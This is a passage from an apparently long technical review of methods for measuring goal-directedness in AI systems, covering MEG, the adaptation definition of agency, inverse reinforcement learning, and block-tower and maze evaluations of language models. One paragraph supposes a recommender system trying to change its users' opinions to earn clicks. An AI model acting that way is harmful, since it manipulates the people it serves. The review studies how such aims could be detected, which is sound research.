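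| Continues training the existing model there (fine-tuning) | The model together with a short round of training | A short training run |
| Puts the frozen model into a changed simulator | The model's behaviour as it gathers experience | Many model calls for each run |
| Describes the change in the prompt | The model's behaviour after it reads the description | One model call for each run |

If each of the 16 settings for the mouse needs about 250 runs, testing them all takes 4,000 model calls when the prompt describes the rules. It takes more than 80,000 in a simulator where the model gets 20 practice moves before the experimenter records its choice. Retraining takes at least 16 training runs, and several times that if the results vary with the random starting weights. That much retraining is feasible for a small network in a toy world, but probably not for a large language model.

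Fine-tuning takes less compute than retraining, but its results are harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning pushes almost any network towards whatever earns reward, so a response may show only that the training worked. Measuring how much fine-tuning the model needs before it responds could be more informative. In the terminal test, if the model's choice has no effect on the reward, training doesn't push the model in a consistent direction. Its weights can still drift, though, and an experimenter could mistake the drift for a response.

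A model may treat a description in its prompt as an instruction. If it reads "the cheese is now usually on the left", it may answer "left" just because that word appears in the prompt. The experimenter can check for this by adding that the mouse will be carried to the right-hand square whatever it chooses. If the model's answers still change with the cheese's location, it is probably reacting to the words rather than the consequences. If the prompt also tells the model to get the cheese, passing the test shows that the model can pursue a goal it is given, but not that it already had that goal.

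Simulators and prompts make some experiments easier than they would be with animals. The experimenter can set any rule in a simulator, as the theorem's fifth assumption requires, and can clear the model's memory before each run so that no habits carry over. Kenton and colleagues expected their algorithms to be most useful where experiments are cheap, as in software simulations.

### Telling a model about a change or letting it find out

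A model that receives a description of a change only has to use that information, while a model in a changed simulator also has to work out what changed. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a small-scale example of the second task, the Game of Hidden Rules. A small network sees a board of objects and chooses one to put in a bucket, also choosing which bucket. The game accepts or rejects the move according to a hidden rule. The experimenter knows the rule and can check whether the frozen network uses the record of accepted and rejected moves to act as if it had inferred the rule. Changing the rule would be a mechanism intervention that the network has to discover for itself.

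Language models often find it hard to work out causal structure. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) had agents built on language models investigate randomly generated causal systems, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Combining observation with experiments helped the agents recover the true structure, but even strong agents struggled with experiments alone. A major weakness was that they stopped investigating too soon, though a consistency check reduced this problem. A language model that doesn't respond to a changed simulator may therefore not have noticed the change.

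Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the two kinds of information by asking 20 language models to choose between two gambles. In one version the prompt stated the odds, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100, and in the other it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. All the models chose differently in the two versions. The difference was modest for models trained to reason and considerable for conversational ones. The models read the past payoffs but did not choose which gambles to try, so the study does not test the part that Yang and colleagues found difficult.

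Some of the gap may come from the evidence, because short histories can mislead even a perfect learner. In Ge and colleagues' example, the history for the 70 per cent gamble contains 15 wins in 20 trials, or 75 per cent. If the mouse keeps its footing with probability 0.6, there is about a 13 per cent chance that it will slip on more than half of 20 practice moves, and a learner with no other information would then head the wrong way. With 100 moves the chance is below 2 per cent.

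Trying both methods is sensible. If a model responds when told about a change but not when it has to discover it, it probably didn't discover the change. If it fails even when told, it may not have the goal the experimenter assumed, or may not be able to work out the best response. With a frozen model, unlike a mouse, the experimenter can also copy a run partway through, ask the copy to predict what each action will do, and let the original continue undisturbed. If the copy predicts correctly and the original still acts as before, the lack of response is better evidence against agency.

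### Computing MEG for a large model

MacDermott and colleagues regard the adaptation algorithms as theoretical and call MEG straightforward to implement. They ran their CliffWorld experiments on a personal laptop, but they warn that the computation may well be intractable in larger settings.

One obstacle is that the algorithm needs access to the environment to run other policies there. For a chatbot, this means finding out how users would reply to messages it never sent. Saved conversations don't contain those replies, and simulated users may not behave like real ones.

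The soft values are also hard to compute, because soft value iteration works backwards through every possible state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token replies, too many to list. Experimenters therefore have to estimate the values from samples, and MacDermott and colleagues note that this gives only an approximate lower bound on MEG.

The values also change whenever the algorithm adjusts the rationality parameter or the utility function, so in principle it has to solve a full planning problem at every step. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025), on the related problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, notes that such nested loops require heavy computation and that the exact soft values are usually unavailable. Its algorithm approximates the values with a limited number of learning steps instead of solving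 for them each time. The analysis covers two-layer networks, which theorists favour partly because they behave almost linearly near their starting weights. Any guarantees for these networks may not carry over to a utility function the size of a language model.

When the goal is unknown, the experimenter also has to choose a class of utility functions and search it. A low score might then mean that the system has no goal, that the class doesn't include its goal, or that the search stopped at a local optimum.

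Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show how to avoid part of this cost. They wanted to find out what a language model had learned to pursue in the last stage of training, which rewards responses that a model of human preferences rates highly. Like MEG, their method builds on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but the baseline is the model before that stage, not a uniform guess. They assume that the trained model's probability for a response *τ* to a prompt *x* is

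π_after(*τ* | *x*) = π_before(*τ* | *x*) × exp(*R*(*x*, *τ*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *R* is the unknown reward and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean adding up all possible responses. Instead, they mix one response from the trained model with several from the earlier one, and train a network to score them so that it can pick out the trained model's response. *Z*(*x*) and the earlier model's probabilities cancel in this comparison, so they need only samples from the two models.

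An example with two responses shows how close this is to MEG. Suppose the earlier model picks each response half the time and the trained model picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the better response's reward is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Averaged over the trained model's choices, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the earlier model's is 0.19, equal to the MEG of the mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

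In general, though, the method doesn't measure goal-directedness. The reward can depend on every detail of the response, so some reward fits any change in the model's behaviour, even a meaningless habit. MEG, by contrast, leaves the system's own actions out of the target. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can lead to the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains the change. Their reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones in every configuration they tried.

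They then used the reward network's activations to break the reward down into features. To find features behind undesirable behaviour, they flagged those whose contribution on known bad examples was more than two standard deviations above average. They tested this threshold against chance, correcting for multiple comparisons.

MacDermott and colleagues planned a different extension, which would define utilities over the hidden states of the network being tested. No such version of MEG seems to have appeared by October 2026. A language model's hidden states after it writes a word depend on that word, so a rich class of utilities over those states could reward whatever the model wrote and would give any deterministic model the maximum score. The experimenter would have to restrict the class, for example to utilities over states that the model computes before it acts and that reflect what its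 earlier actions achieved.

Other researchers avoid soft values. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares a model's performance with what its capabilities would allow, which requires separate tests of those capabilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* counts how often the model chooses an optimal action, which is easy in a small grid where the experimenter can compute the best route. Both methods need a known task, so researchers can't use them to search for an unknown goal.

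### Whether the tests need to be practical

In the discussion about computing cost, Everitt gave a different reply from Kenton's. He wrote that the work's primary value was conceptual clarification, because causality underlies many other ideas in AI safety, such as influence, incentives and agency. "Whether there are practical causal inference algorithms or not is almost irrelevant", he added.

The best support for this view is that Kenton and colleagues found the misleading diagram of the actor and critic, and the hidden link in the recommender's click model, without running an experiment. They could do this because each part of those systems had a known specification.

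The developers of a large language model specify how it learns but can't derive from this what it will do. To find out whether it would adapt to a new situation, researchers have to test it in that situation or rely on experiments with similar models. Yet worries about the safety of such systems motivated the research, and Kenton and colleagues present their algorithm as a way to discover agents "from empirical data", so their claim is practical as well as conceptual.

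So Everitt's reply works for designs that people can analyse by hand, and much less well for trained networks. Even for trained networks, the concepts reduce the work by identifying which experiments to run. An experimenter who suspects that a recommender is trying to change its users' opinions doesn't need to find all the edges among its variables. They only need to change how opinions respond to posts, let the system learn this, and see whether its recommendations change. If they do, the experimenter can repeat the test with users' opinions no longer affecting the system's score, to find out whether it was changing opinions for their own sake or for the clicks.

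## What has been measured in language models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have run Kenton and colleagues' full discovery procedure on a large language model or published a MEG score for one. Researchers have instead given language models a goal in a small simulated world and measured how well they pursue it. A model can fail such a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has, and two evaluations have tried to distinguish these two causes.

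### Skill and effort

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines goal-directedness as a propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A model that measures badly but does its best with the results can be fully goal-directed. One that measures well but doesn't bother to do so isn't. The score is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀)

- *R* is the model's average result on the task.
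- *R*₀ is the average result of choosing actions at random.
- *R*_c is the best average result that a system with the model's capabilities could get.

Suppose a mouse with a poor sense of smell can tell which side the cheese is on 60 per cent of the time, and always goes where the smell seems stronger. It does as well as its sense of smell allows, so its GD is 1, although its MEG is 0.02. A mouse with a perfect sense of smell that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time has a higher MEG, 0.19, but a lower GD, 0.6.

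The researchers tested models in a world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. The model only has to state its answer.
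- **Plan and execute:** solve the same problem and build the towers. One action in five, on average, goes wrong at random, and one reply in five contains an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined:** do all this without knowing the heights.

To estimate *R*_c, the researchers tested each part of a task separately, for example by asking a model only for the height of one block. They then simulated a system that made the same errors but otherwise chose the best blocks. With blocks of 6, 8 and 10 cm, a tower of two random blocks averages 16 cm, and the tallest possible is 18 cm. If the simulated system averaged 17.8 cm and the model's real towers averaged 17.2 cm, the model's GD would be 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67.

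The experiments, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since replaced by newer ones. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks with unknown heights. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built towers that weren't the best possible. With one reading each, an 8 cm block will look taller than a 9 cm block about one time in five, but with ten readings each, this happens less than one time in 200.

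A long conversation can also make a model perform worse. To check whether length was the main cause, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause of their worse performance.

The researchers also tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked by adding a line to its system prompt that either urged it to "really go for it" or told it that its answer didn't matter. On the information-gathering task, encouragement improved its results and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it remained far below what the researchers thought it could do. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the model's shortfall on this task was too small to be certain of.

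A more general difficulty is that the estimate of a model's capabilities already depends on its effort. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash only had to measure the height of a block. It averaged three readings and got an answer 0.2 cm too low, though it could have taken thirty. Errors like this lower *R*_c, so a model that is equally careless in the capability tests and the full task can get a GD of 1. The researchers explicitly assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. But they also use the number of readings in the one-block task as a separate sign of goal-directedness, so the same behaviour counts both as a limit on capability and as a lack of effort.

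The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD measures something stable about them. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. However, all of this evidence comes from one blocks environment.

GD measures competence, adjusted for ability. It doesn't test the adaptation definition, because the effects of the actions don't change between conditions, or predictability by a utility function, because the researchers specify the goal instead of looking for one. GD also counts the pursuit of any competing aim as a lack of effort. For example, a model may stop measuring early because training has taught it to finish quickly.

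### Finding the way through a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a simpler task and also examines the network's internal states. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, receives a complete map as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal. The maps range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two squares. The researchers generated 300 maps, ran the model ten times on each, and used a search algorithm to find the best moves.

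The share of the model's moves that were optimal, a measure of its competence, was 100 per cent on open floors and 66.6 per cent in mazes with a single route. It also fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest maps to 78.7 per cent on the largest.

They also allow a rough estimate of MEG. In a maze with a single route, exactly one of the four moves brings the model closer to the goal. If the utility is 1 for each such move and 0 for any other, the score per move is

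ln 4 + 0.666 ln 0.666 + 0.334 ln(0.334 / 3) ≈ 0.38

out of a possible 1.39. A proper calculation would use a utility for reaching the goal and work backwards through the maze, which is easy with at most 225 squares. So MEG is practical in a world this small, even for a large model. But the score would mostly reflect how well the model finds its way. It would be low for a model that was trying hard and kept getting lost.

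The researchers also reflected the maps, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged their rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which made the maps harder. Across 300 pairs of maps, none of their measures of behaviour changed significantly. The model therefore tracks the goal and doesn't just follow a habit such as going right, so it at least matches the frozen network that heads for the cheese wherever it is. But "up" always moved the model up, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would adapt to reversed controls and doesn't test the adaptation definition.

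### Changing what a key does

An experiment with keys comes closer to the adaptation definition because it changes what an action leads to. In one kind of map, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. In another, the researchers removed the door, so the key was useless. A third had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it.

| Map | Use of the key | Runs in which the model picked it up | Runs in which it reached the goal |
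|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | Opens the only route | 100% | 100% |
| No door | None | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equal routes | None | 67.3% | 71.4% |

The model mostly stopped collecting the key once the key was no longer useful, as one would expect if it had been collecting the key to reach the goal rather than for its own sake.

The key still had some influence on the model's moves. In the maps without a door, 75 per cent of the model's few bad moves took it towards the key. In the maps with two routes, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half expected if it had no preference. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs on maps with a key and 75.5 per cent on matching maps without one, a small difference for about a hundred pairs of runs.

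The experiment is an incomplete test of the adaptation definition. The model's weights didn't change, and it could see on the map whether there was a door, so its policy changed only if the policy includes what the model has read in the current run. The researchers also changed what the key does in only one way, and didn't check whether the model would still favor one route over another if its moves had no effect.

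The same maps would allow a fuller test. An experimenter could reverse the controls, tell the model so, and see whether it reversed its moves. The experimenter could then check whether the model still moved toward the goal after learning that, like the mouse that is going to be carried, it would end up there whatever it did.

### The map inside the network

A model that makes a bad move may have the wrong goal, or it may have misread the map. To tell which, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input. Each probe predicted what was on a square from the square's coordinates and the activations of one layer.

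A non-linear probe classified around 70 per cent of squares correctly. On the 11-by-11 maps it classified 75.7 per cent correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The non-linear probe identified the goal's square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its predicted goal location was on average less than two squares from the true one, even on the largest maps. It was much worse at identifying walls.

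The whole map is in the prompt, so this shows only that the network retains a rough version of it. As with alignment maps, a powerful probe may also have computed the map by itself. The poor results for walls are mild evidence against this, because a probe that could reconstruct the map from the activations should have recovered the walls too.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map the probe had recovered, and on average 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9 per cent were right on the recovered one, so many of the mistakes may have come from an imprecise map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since one or two of the four moves are usually right on any map. The real map also predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map at every map size, which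 the researchers attribute to having reduced an imprecise location to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares for the model and the goal, the recovered maps did better than the real one, but allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as right.

The network's internal states changed while the model reasoned about its next move. A second kind of probe predicted that move 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the recovered maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Before the reasoning, the probe also predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that reasoning shifts the network's focus from the overall map and longer plans to the immediate choice.

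These results don't show that the map causes the behaviour. The researchers tested this by replaced some of the network's activations with those from a run in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the network read the map or just before it gave its answer. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect on the moves. The recovered map therefore doesn't yet count as a belief by the standard of causal abstraction.

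### What an observer can infer from behaviour

The maze researchers looked inside the network partly because behaviour alone can leave a system's goal uncertain. They cite two theoretical results on how much uncertainty remains, one more encouraging than the other.

The hopeful result comes from Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that in any single environment, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a mouse always takes the shortest path to some cheese and there are seeds along it, an observer can't tell whether the mouse also likes seeds. Moving the seeds off the path would show whether it does.

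An experimenter who can build any environment can find the whole reward function in two steps. The first step finds the best and worst places. The agent can either stay where it is or swap to another place, and its choice shows which it prefers. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best place, and the same method finds the worst. In the second step, the agent chooses between staying in one of the other places and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. For example, if cheese is the best outcome and nothing is the worst, an agent that is indifferent between seeds and a 60 per cent chance of cheese values seeds at 0.6, on a scale where nothing is 0 and cheese is 1. With 100 places and a precision of 0.01, the two steps together take about 20 experiments.

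Experiments can determine an agent's rewards exactly, except for the units and the zero point, but they can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and happens to behave as it does. Without such experiments, the uncertainty is large. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. Even with the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

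The method assumes optimal choice, which is a problem for language models, since GPT-OSS-20B made the best move only two times out of three in the hardest mazes. Finding the value of one place takes about seven choices, each depending on the one before. A model that makes each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time gets all seven right only 48 per cent of the time. Repeating each question would correct random errors, but not a systematic bias such as the one towards keys, which would appear in the result as part of the model's reward.

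Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, reach a less hopeful conclusion about an observer who can't experiment freely. They assume a system has learned exactly what each of its actions does in its current environment and always picks the one it expects to be best. The observer sees the results of every action and tries to predict what the system will do when the environment changes.

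Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Forty per cent of its patients have healthy blood pressure, and among these A always works and B works half the time. Suppose that all patients now start taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The AI won't necessarily choose A, because the data don't show how the other 60 per cent will respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is healthy. A could work for anywhere between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, and B for between 20 and 80 per cent. The AI could have learned a model of the world in which A works for 80 per cent and B for 20 per cent, or one in which A works for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent, and both would fit the data perfectly.

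In cases like this, let *p* be the share of patients who already had the new condition, and *a* and *b* the success rates of the better and the worse treatment among them. The observer can be sure that the AI won't choose the worse treatment only if

*p*(*a* − *b*) > 1 − *p*

Here the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. With the same success rates, the observer could exclude B only if more than two thirds of the patients had started with healthy blood pressure.

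Observing the system in several environments narrows the range of choices it might make. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and nobody knows how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. If the system is pursuing something that merely tends to accompany the patients' recovery, an observer who doesn't know how closely the two are related can't rule out any choice either.

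These bounds apply to predictions of what a system will do, and most of them take its utility as known. They matter for the block and maze evaluations because those used a narrow range of conditions. Without assumptions about what a model has learned, its success there is weak evidence of how it would act if the controls were reversed. The adaptation test avoids this problem because evaluators make the change and observe the result, but they have to do this for every kind of change that matters.

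### Whether the scores are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measurements of goal-directedness can't be objective. Besides their odd cases of stones and black holes, they raise the problem of how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from other mice, and it may want to eat now or later. One can always add a further condition to a description of its goal, and they see no general way to tell which description is correct.

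Experimenters can answer many of these questions one at a time. If they swap the cheese for seeds and the mouse loses interest, it didn't want just any food. But there are always more questions to ask, and the experimenter chooses which ones, so a score is relative to a list of variables. The score isn't a matter of opinion, because two observers who use the same variables, data and method will get the same one. They can't, however, get a single complete description of what the mouse wants. Defenders of MEG can accept that such scores only measure how well a model fits a system, since that is what MEG is meant to measure.

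Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that adjusting for capability, as GD does, might in theory deal with the stone and the black hole. For the black hole, GD is 0/0, because nothing the mouse does makes a difference, and an undefined score is at least not misleading. But the stone can still score as perfectly goal-directed. Suppose the modeller lists three possible moves, one of which leads to the cheese, and the random baseline can make all of them. The baseline gets the cheese a third of the time. The stone never gets it, and nothing else with the stone's capabilities could. The stone's GD is therefore (0 − 1/3) / (0 − 1/3) = 1. As with MEG, the result depends on which actions the modeller allows.

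Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They explain that many different weight settings can do the same job. But sorting data points into two classes is a very limited example of having a goal, and an experimenter could probably have identified each network's task by running it on both. The probes of GPT-OSS-20B read activations while the model was working, so this result isn't direct evidence against them.

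They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. Their example is a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow, and so is directed towards cheese without having any concept of it. As with the coin in the video game, an experimenter could separate the two by putting a yellow block in one corner and white cheese in another.

They concede that goal-directedness scores may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and keep to settings where those assumptions are reasonable. For safety, they would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. They acknowledge that people may use the systems in ways the simulations didn't include. This is a serious limitation given Bellot and colleagues' result that observations from one setting don't determine behaviour in another without assumptions about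 what the system has learned and what it is trying to achieve.
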